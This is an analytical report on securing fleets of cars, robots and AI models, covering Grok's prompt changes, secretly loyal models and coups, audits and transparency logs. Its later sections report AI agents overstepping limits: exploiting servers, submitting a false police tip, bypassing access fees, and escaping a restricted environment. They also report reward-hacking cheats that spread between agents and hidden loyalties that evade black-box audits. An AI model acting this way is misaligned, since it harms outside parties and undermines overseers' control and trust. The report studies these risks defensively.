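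Even a slight overload can cause long delays. Suppose a company's staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 12 come in each minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait six minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Staffing for an average day doesn't help much, because a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

Waymo also used the connection that the cars depended on to help end the disruption. It paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders.

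Waymo's update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it also removes some human checks that the company once thought necessary. The safety of this change depends on how often those checks corrected a car's mistake, and Waymo's account gives no figure for this. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also cut the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to request help.

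### Two million car alarms with the same key

An update can reach a device in a car only if someone knows the device is there. Since 2017, car dealers in Southern California have installed an anti-theft alarm, sold as KARR and SWDS, under the dashboards of new cars. Its owner controls it from a phone over Bluetooth. If a buyer declines the paid service, the dealer leaves the alarm in the car, still active. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that at least 2.2 million cars on the road have the alarm.

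Researchers at the university found that every alarm accepted the same secret key. Anyone who had extracted it could unlock a car's doors or disable its starter from up to five yards away. The attack can't stop a running engine, and it doesn't start the car, although a thief who gets inside can do that with a locksmith's tools. The alarms broadcast identifiers that volunteers have recorded in public databases, so an attacker may be able to look up where a particular car parks.

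The researchers told the manufacturer, Acrisure, about the flaw in January 2025. Acrisure met them soon afterwards and took some initial steps, but it did not release the repair until 20 July 2026, 18 months later and three weeks before the researchers were due to present their work (Yu, Wei and colleagues, *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, 2026). The company said it had "responded promptly" and that the flaw was highly complex and posed a low risk in practice (KPBS, *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system*, 2026).

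Acrisure has a point about the risk, since an attacker has to stand near each car. But once one attacker has done the complex part, anyone with the key can put it in an app, as the researchers did. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18411* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity as high. The weakness was avoidable, since Yu and colleagues found three of the six similar systems they examined to be robust.

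Many of the cars may not get the repair, because the owner has to download the company's app and install the new software. About half of the owners, with roughly a million cars between them, don't know that they have the alarm, so they have no reason to look for an update. Some of them bought their cars second-hand. The Autopian's *Hackers May Be Able To Remotely Unlock Or Disable Your Car* points out that a carmaker could use its records to write to every affected owner, as it does for a recall. Acrisure instead planned to publicise the repair through its app, its website and the dealers.

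Subaru repaired a comparable flaw within 24 hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026). Researchers had found that an attacker who knew only a car's number plate and the owner's surname or email address could use Subaru's internal website to unlock the car, start it and see where it had been for the past year. Subaru could act so quickly because the flaw was on its own server and no car needed new software. But connecting the cars to a central server also made the flaw more dangerous, because an attacker could have used it from anywhere in the world. The alarm's flaw was much harder both to exploit at scale and to repair.

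The researchers recommend that alarms like these accept a new phone only after someone presses a button inside the car. This would stop a stranger outside a locked car even if the stranger had the key.

### Unitree's robots

The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoid robots delivered worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*.

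In September 2025, researchers examined what Unitree's G1 humanoid robot sends to the company. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics with Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, reports that the robot contacted two servers within five seconds of starting up, then sent a detailed report on the state of its systems every five minutes. A fuller study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), traced the reports to servers in China and found that the program that manages the robot's updates also receives commands.

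The robot also has microphones, a camera and software that can stream video to the cloud. *Cybersecurity AI* argues that somebody could use them for surveillance, but the researchers could not confirm that the robot had sent any sound or pictures. The evidence therefore supports only a claim of undisclosed telemetry.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect only if the user permits it. Once connected, they send basic data, such as serial numbers and the machine's health, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. The system reports that the researchers captured could well be this health data, but Unitree and the researchers still disagree about where the data went and whether users had agreed to send it. A company that wanted to settle such a dispute could publish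 a list of everything its robots transmit and let customers turn transmission off.

Makris and Finisterre also found a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. It affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. As with the car alarms, the robots relied on built-in keys that their owners could not change. A captured robot could find and take over others nearby, so the attack could spread through a warehouse without further human help. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes this as the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that IEEE Spectrum was aware of.

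Attackers could have cut Unitree's robots off from the company's servers without breaking into those servers. Makris warned that an intruder could hide a malicious program in a robot and block new software without the owner noticing. Unitree might then release a fix that the compromised robots never install. The same risk is why Uptane advises carmakers to have dealers inspect compromised vehicles.

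The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped replying in July, and they published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, the company announced that it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out soon. Meanwhile, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. This would also stop the telemetry, but it would prevent the robots from downloading the repairs.

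Unitree's record made people less willing to trust its explanations. Researchers had earlier found that its Go1 robot dog contained a remote-access service that the company had not told customers about. Makris could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a back door or had just been sloppy, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Pandaily reports that in a related incident, hackers obtained the management keys for a remote connection service used by the Go1 and gained control. The company's intentions make little difference to the owner of a hijacked robot, but matter more to a government deciding whether to let the company sell new ones.

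### American rules on foreign cars and robots

The US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025. It covers the system a passenger car uses to communicate with the outside world and the software that drives the car without a human. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars with such software if it comes from a supplier under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The equivalent ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030. Carmakers with close ties to China or Russia may not sell any new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there, unless the department gives them special permission.

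The rule therefore identifies the parts of a car that make up the link, but restricts them based on who supplies them. It would not have affected the car alarms, because their maker is American. An American carmaker could also use a single key for every car and still comply, while a Chinese company would be in violation even if it followed Uptane perfectly.

Ownership is still worth considering because Uptane relies on the manufacturer and the suppliers that write and sign the software. It limits what an outsider can do with a stolen key or a hacked server, but a government that can give those companies orders can get software signed without stealing their keys. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and the US government showed with Fable 5 how quickly a letter can take effect. Better signatures can't remove this risk. A ban on certain owners addresses it, but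 does nothing about careless security at companies with acceptable owners.

The rule can also discourage repairs. It exempts Chinese software that existed before 17 March 2026, but only if no company under Chinese control maintains or changes it after that date. If someone finds a security flaw in the software, the carmaker can keep the exemption only by having someone other than the Chinese supplier fix it, even though that supplier knows the software best.

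On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced advanced robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines, to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anybody can import or sell them in the United States, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

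The FCC's test is cruder than the Commerce Department's. According to Humanoid.guide's *US restrictions target Chinese humanoid robots over security*, the listing does not name China and covers any robot below a threshold for American content. A robot from Germany or Japan could fail even if its maker had excellent security and no ties to China. The share of American parts in a robot is also a poor guide to who can send it commands or where its data goes.

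Some of the government's evidence concerned the link itself. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that officials cited a flaw, discovered in 2026, that had exposed camera feeds and home maps from thousands of household robots. An American manufacturer could make the same mistake, and the listing would not stop it from selling the robot.

A foreign manufacturer can apply for conditional approval of a new model, though Sidley considers this harder to get than approval for drones, routers or power inverters. Only one department can grant it, and robots have no equivalent of the list of pre-approved drones. The department could still use the process to examine the link, by asking each applicant where the robot's data goes, who can sign its updates, and whether one stolen key would give access to every machine. Manufacturers with good answers would then have some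 chance of approval, and others would have a reason to improve.

Congress is considering a narrower measure, the GUARD Act, which would prohibit the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House passed it in July 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. It too restricts robots based on where they come from, which is easier to defend for an army than for a household because an army has to plan for the possibility that the manufacturer's government will be its enemy.

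Some countries regulate the link directly. Two United Nations regulations, R155 and R156, require carmakers, whoever owns them, to manage cybersecurity risks and deliver updates securely. The European Union applies both to new cars, but the United States does not. These rules might not cover an alarm that a dealer installs after the car leaves the factory. To protect drivers with such alarms, a regulator would have to extend the duties to companies that sell add-on devices and require them to keep records of who has their devices.

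Under the American bans, people can apparently keep using the robots they have, and Chinese companies can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved, PBS reports. The owner of a G1 bought in 2025 therefore still depends on Unitree for repairs. Blocking Unitree's updates would remove one way for a hostile government to reach the robot, but it would also leave every flaw found later open to anyone within Bluetooth range.

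## Who may change every copy: Grok's altered instructions and the risk of hidden loyalties

Signed updates protect a fleet from outsiders who forge software or break into a server, but much less from an insider who can use the company's own update channel. In May 2025 somebody rewrote part of the system prompt for Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts.

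### Two failures in two months

The change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to xAI's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompts. It did not name the person or say when it reversed the change, though the strange replies stopped the same day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

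xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later Grok failed again, this time because of an official update. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated code that Grok depended on, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The code update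 was live for 16 hours, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

xAI blamed old code in the update, which had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly right, but they call for different repairs. A company can remove a piece of code quickly, while a fault in the underlying model may need new training. Outsiders could check neither explanation, because xAI had promised to publish only the prompts.

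The evidence on whether xAI kept its promises is mixed. It published the prompts, which let reporters connect the new instructions with the posts that followed. But the programmer Simon Willison found that an instruction xAI quoted in its own account of the July failure, telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the published history. Willison judged xAI's manual publishing of prompts inadequate and suggested that the public collection should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

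xAI still had the collection on GitHub in September 2026, although its presence there doesn't prove that Grok runs on those prompts. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's collection, unless he thought it too incomplete or out of date to count.

xAI's promise of constant monitoring looks worse, because a team watching Grok's answers should have noticed praise for Hitler well before the 16 hours were up, even if the worst posts came late in that period. Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI tightened its review of prompt changes. A stricter review might not have prevented the July failure, since xAI never described the update behind it as unauthorised.

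A less obvious problem appeared the same month in a new version, Grok 4. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and tried to match it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it should do this because it knew which company made it. The company changed the prompts to stop this. If xAI's explanation is correct, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone asking it to.

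### From a changed prompt to a hidden loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a much more serious version of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argued that a few people who control a widely used model could train it to serve them secretly. Copies in government offices and the armed forces would then share that hidden loyalty, and those people might use the copies to seize power.

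*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of work on the problem, gives a more exact definition. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and its operators, auditors and users don't know about it. The actor, whom researchers call the principal, could be a state, a company or one executive. In the simplest kind of loyalty, a set phrase triggers a set action. In the most ambitious kind, the model would look for chances to help its principal in every task and choose its own methods. Researchers have built only narrow examples.

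A loyalty trained into a model's weights would reach further than the May change to Grok's system prompt, because every copy of the model carries the weights. A developer's system prompt affects only the copies that receive it. Businesses that build on a model usually write their own prompts, and a copy on an isolated network would never have received an edit made for X. A trained loyalty would also be harder to detect, because nobody can read weights as they can read a prompt.

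The argument depends on several premises, and Grok's case supports only some of them:

| Premise | Does Grok's case support it? |
|---|---|
| Governments, armies and businesses rely on a small number of models | No, it has little bearing on this |
| A few people can change a model's behaviour for all its users | Yes: one edit changed Grok's answers across X |
| Some of those people would abuse that power | Partly: somebody evaded review to impose a political answer |
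| A loyalty can stay hidden from staff, testers and users | No: users noticed each problem quickly |
| Loyal copies could do enough to put their principal in power | No |

Government reliance on AI is growing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI every day or several times a week. But they don't all use the same model, and most presumably use it for office work.

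In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), Davidson said that Musk was "totally shameless" in altering Grok's prompts to promote political views he liked. The public record doesn't establish that Musk was responsible for the May change, since xAI never said who made it. In July, the company did steer Grok's political tone, but it used instructions that anyone could read. Planting a secret loyalty in a chatbot would also be much more extreme than openly tilting it, and Davidson thought there was a chance that executives would find that unacceptable.

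Whether secretly loyal copies could put anyone in power depends on abilities that AI may gain later. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, names three that would make a hidden loyalty catastrophic: doing AI research without human help, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. He worries most about the first, because he expects it soonest. A secretly loyal model that trains its successors could pass its loyalty on to them and behave well for years.

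Military copies also might not all share one loyalty. Davidson does not expect a general-purpose model to fly drones directly. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems, so the general model would have to plant its loyalty in each one it helped design. Military contractors might have people or other AI models review those designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson called planting the loyalties a significant technical hurdle that might be impossible to clear.

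Davidson told his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a number he called "very made up". The estimate included coups by a head of state as well as by a company. A president might not need secrecy, because he could openly order that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with open loyalties, while hidden ones need technical defences. Those public checks would probably work on a company that tilts its chatbot, but they are less reassuring against a president who already punishes critics.

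### Would somebody notice?

Planting a hidden loyalty might not require many people to keep quiet. Davidson thinks the staff best placed to do it are those who carry out the final training that gives a model its character, because they could add a stage and not report it. They would not necessarily need help from the colleagues who test the model. If they could read the code for those tests, they could train the model to pass them, so Davidson recommends keeping the two teams' work separate.

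Even a small group would take a considerable risk. Other employees might run their own tests, and training leaves records that somebody would have to delete. If anyone kept a copy of the weights, a better test invented five years later could expose the scheme. Davidson thinks these dangers might make a company wait until it has AI capable enough to plan around the tests. But he is unsure, and he still calls the risk of a company coup "very real" if companies spread their models widely.

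But AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know. It now writes much of the developers' own code. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. Anthropic has also had AI agents devise and carry out training to correct faults such as deception and flattery, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. An AI system may therefore help prepare the next update to itself or its successor. One insider with such a system might be able to do work that would once have required a team of accomplices.

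The insider would still have to tell the AI what to do in fairly plain language, which Banerjee sees as an opportunity for defenders. A company could monitor what its staff ask its AI researchers to do, which is easier than checking everything those systems produce. This should work well against a rogue engineer, but less well against a chief executive who can have the monitoring switched off.

A government could also check a model against its rivals by giving Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and investigating when one of them disagrees, because an attacker who controls one company's model is unlikely to control its competitors' models too. Banerjee gives this check considerable weight but admits two exceptions. A foreign intelligence service might get into several companies. One company might also pull so far ahead that no other model could check its model's work, which he thinks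 is more likely than not. Comparison is also a weak defence when good answers differ, as they do on most questions of policy or strategy.

Customers who test a model before relying on it may still miss a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models of three sizes a hidden loyalty to one politician, which appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out. Auditors who could only prompt the models and read the output then tried to find it. None of the five standard ways of questioning the models worked when the auditors did not know which politician the models favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty.

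Auditors who knew the politician's name did somewhat better, exposing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers to direct questions. If each question has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, an auditor who asks 30 has about a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people, mostly heads of government, senior officials and AI executives, are the most likely principals. Asking 30 questions about each would take only 750 questions.

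A real attacker would be harder to catch than this calculation suggests. In some of Lamerton and Roger's other models, which had learned the loyalty from a smaller share of their training data, direct questions worked 3% of the time or not at all. At 3%, the chance that at least one of 30 questions works falls to about 60%. An attacker could also train a model to withstand these questions. If the auditors had to consider every insider with access to training, Banerjee's list would grow from 25 names to between 500 and 2,000.

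Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small share, though less precisely as they became rarer. Two later studies suggest that such screening has gaps. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model behave badly. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data.

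Filan also objected that a company that trained a secretly loyal model would have shown that a model can hide its aims, and should then worry that this one was hiding aims of its own. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one in 20 chance of handing power to a rogue AI. Davidson replied that a company could keep some of its best tests out of the training, which would give it good grounds to trust a model that fooled everyone else. But he conceded that a coup would require pushing the model into the army faster than its rivals, and that an executive who feared rogue AI would hesitate to do that. The objection is reassuring only if executives take that danger seriously.

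### Requiring several people to approve a change

A company can reduce its dependence on any one person by requiring several people to approve each new prompt or set of weights. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but somebody bypassed it. Approval only works if the servers reject any prompt that lacks the required signatures, just as a car can reject software that doesn't have enough valid signatures.

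It also matters who chooses the reviewers. Suppose 50 people may review changes, and one of them wants to make an improper change and has five accomplices among the other 49. If he can pick his own reviewer, he will always succeed. If the system picks one at random, his chance is 5/49, or about 10%. With two random reviewers, it falls to 5/49 × 4/48, or less than 1%. But if he could quietly submit the change 20 times, his chance would rise to about 16%, so a refusal should alert somebody instead of just returning the request.

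Requiring more people to approve a prompt change slows it down, which matters when a fix is urgent, as it was in April 2025 when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt overnight to contain the model's flattery. A company could let one person on duty restore a prompt that reviewers had already approved, and require several people to approve any new wording. That rule would have let one person undo the May change to Grok, but OpenAI needed new wording, so a company also has to keep reviewers available at night and on weekends.

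Shared approval is weakest against the person who employs the reviewers. If Musk had wanted a change to Grok, two xAI engineers probably could not have blocked it for long. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that access rules for training systems apply to executives too. A company could go further and require one of the approvals to come from someone it cannot dismiss, such as an outside trustee. Developers would rightly object that an outsider could delay their releases, but the trustee would need that power to block a change.

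Reviewers have to understand what they are approving. They can read a prompt in a few minutes, but they can judge new weights only from test results and training records. If AI agents wrote the training code, selected the data and ran the tests, the reviewers may be approving a summary that another AI wrote. The approval rule should at least cover changes that AI agents make, and a model from a different developer could examine those changes before a person approves them.

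### Published prompts, outside audits and the right to refuse

Published prompts let outsiders see how a company has told its model to behave. Willison could compare the prompts for two versions of Claude line by line, because Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. Editors may also hesitate to make a change if they know the public will read it.

A published prompt is useful only if it is complete and current, and the sentence missing from xAI's collection shows how a manual process can fail. Even a complete prompt does not show the rest of the system. According to xAI, the July failure came from code that brought users' posts into Grok's answers. The prompt would also not have shown that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, if the model did so without being instructed to. A company that wanted to hide a loyalty would put it in the weights, where reading the prompt would not reveal it.

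Outside auditors could look there, if developers let them. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors should see the training data and not just talk to the finished model. Researchers are also trying to find out from a model's internal workings whether it gives one person or country special treatment. This is difficult because a model naturally stores a lot of information about famous people, and an auditor has to distinguish knowledge of a president from loyalty to him. One way to do this is to change only the name in a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

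An audit covers only the version the auditors saw. The developer could change the model the next day, or give the auditors incomplete records. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. The tools that monitor a model in use may also be untrustworthy, since researchers have planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with very few training examples. The research agenda recommends that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose model they are testing.

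Customers would be safer still if they could test each version themselves and refuse it. The Pentagon had the right to do this with Claude, though a developer can shape a model before delivering it. Most customers lack the bargaining power and staff to do the same. A bank could test whether a new version handles loan applications properly, but it could hardly search for a loyalty to a foreign intelligence service.

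The right to refuse an update is also useful only if the customer has a good alternative. A customer that stays on the old version will miss security repairs, and the old version may contain the same loyalty. A customer that already uses a second supplier can switch, and the research agenda advises governments to buy from several suppliers. This would also limit the damage from an undetected loyalty, because a principal who controlled one model would control only part of the government's AI. However, staff would have to maintain, secure and test several systems.

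### Apple's public log

A developer could show one version of its software to auditors and run another. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, partly to make that kind of substitution visible. The service handles requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that need a larger AI model than the device can run. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before Apple uses a new version of the server software, it calculates the software's hash and enters it in a public log.
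2. When a server starts, its security hardware records the hash of the software it has loaded and signs an attestation containing it.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the same hash in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
5. Apple publishes the software itself, so that researchers can calculate the hash, confirm that it matches the log and look for flaws.

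If an Apple engineer secretly changed the software on a server, the software's hash would change too. The phone would not find the new hash in the log, so it would not send that server anything the server could read. The engineer could add the altered software to the log, but then anyone could see that a new version existed.

The log also has to stop Apple from secretly altering past entries. Public logs of this kind typically combine hashes in a tree. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The log's software hashes A and B together, does the same with C and D, and then hashes the two results into a single code for the whole log. If Apple later altered B, the codes for the pair and the whole log would both change, and anyone who had saved the earlier code for the log would notice. The method stays fast as the log grows, since a phone needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an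 entry belongs to a log of a million entries.

A dishonest operator might still show one log to most people and a different one to a person it wanted to spy on. The two logs would have different overall codes, so users or independent observers can detect the trick by comparing the codes they received, but it could work if nobody compares them.

Apple's design would not transfer easily to Grok on X. An iPhone can block requests to unlisted servers, but Grok's replies appear as public posts on a network with the same owner as the chatbot, and no user's device stands between the prompt and the post. xAI could let outsiders check attestations from Grok's servers, with the prompt included in the hash. The May change would then have either left a public trace at 3:15 a.m. or caused the servers to fail the check. People would have learned quickly that something had changed, though they also learned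 this from Grok's replies about South Africa.

A log would be more valuable against a change with no obvious symptoms. It can prove that a hospital and an army received the same weights, or that a developer replaced a model a week after its audit, but not that the weights are harmless. Apple's research tools let outsiders run the server software with demonstration models, which helps them check how the software handles private data but not what Apple's own model has learned. Apple also designs the phone, the server and the security hardware, so users depend on one company for every step of the check. The company allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software, so a bad version could be in use for most of that time before researchers can examine it.

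A developer that keeps its weights secret could still publish their hash. If it also had to leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian, auditors could retest that copy whenever someone invented a better test, and the hash would prove that they had the version customers used. An executive planning a hidden loyalty would then have to fool future tests as well as present ones. The custodian would have to guard the copy as carefully as the developer guards its own, because a thief could steal the weights from either.

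## Watching many copies at once: agents that act on real systems and copy one another

Even when nobody tampers with a model, individual copies can do things its developer never intended. Many copies now work as agents that browse websites, run programs and send messages with little supervision, so their mistakes can affect people who never chose to use AI. A developer can correct every hosted copy within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only after someone notices the fault.

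### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described four kinds of action Claude had taken on other organisations' websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. All of this happened during Anthropic's evaluations or internal use, not during use by customers. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

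In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

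Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and a better instruction might have prevented the false tip.

Other cases are harder to blame on the instructions. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's data fee by copying an access token from the agency's public dashboard and sending its own queries to the database. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for this tendency to work around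 an obstacle instead of stopping.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. The disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested, though the test was fairly easy because the engineers already knew what the tools had to catch.

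The company found these cases in a review it began in July, after more serious incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but the search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. That review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

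Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins, even though it had these transcripts and was free to read them. A developer usually sees less of what its customers' agents do, so it may take even longer to find similar behaviour there, or never find it.

Customers sometimes notice such behavior themselves. An employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Claude, to book a place in a gym class. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed and, without being asked, removed another person from a waiting list. The Australian broadcaster ABC made that case public, but nobody knows how many similar ones go unreported.

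### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In the four break-ins, a single copy of Claude acted alone. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to conceal evidence. But businesses increasingly run teams of agents that build on one another's work, and bad behavior might spread within a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments.

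Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Suppose a test wrongly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails it, but an agent could cheat by adding a special line that returns 5 for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submitted code. Code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected if it failed.

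When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the file showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Approval increased cheating even without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
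|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program could pass. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

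Honest agents could stop much of the spread by speaking up early. When a teammate warned about an unlabeled cheat in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and none of the code was labelled. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence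 that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem.

The experiments have other limits as a guide for businesses. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, and that total counts an agent again in every round of the longer experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the faulty test always failed honest work, which is less common in real jobs. The results are better evidence that cheating can spread than of how often it does.

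Agents that work for different customers normally can't see each other's files either, so a way to cheat can't spread directly from one company's agents to another's, but it can spread through the public internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted a new training technique on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants in a public contest had already copied the technique, including Claude Opus 4.7, which read the post and credited it. No harm followed because the technique was sound, but agents could pick up a way to cheat in the same way.

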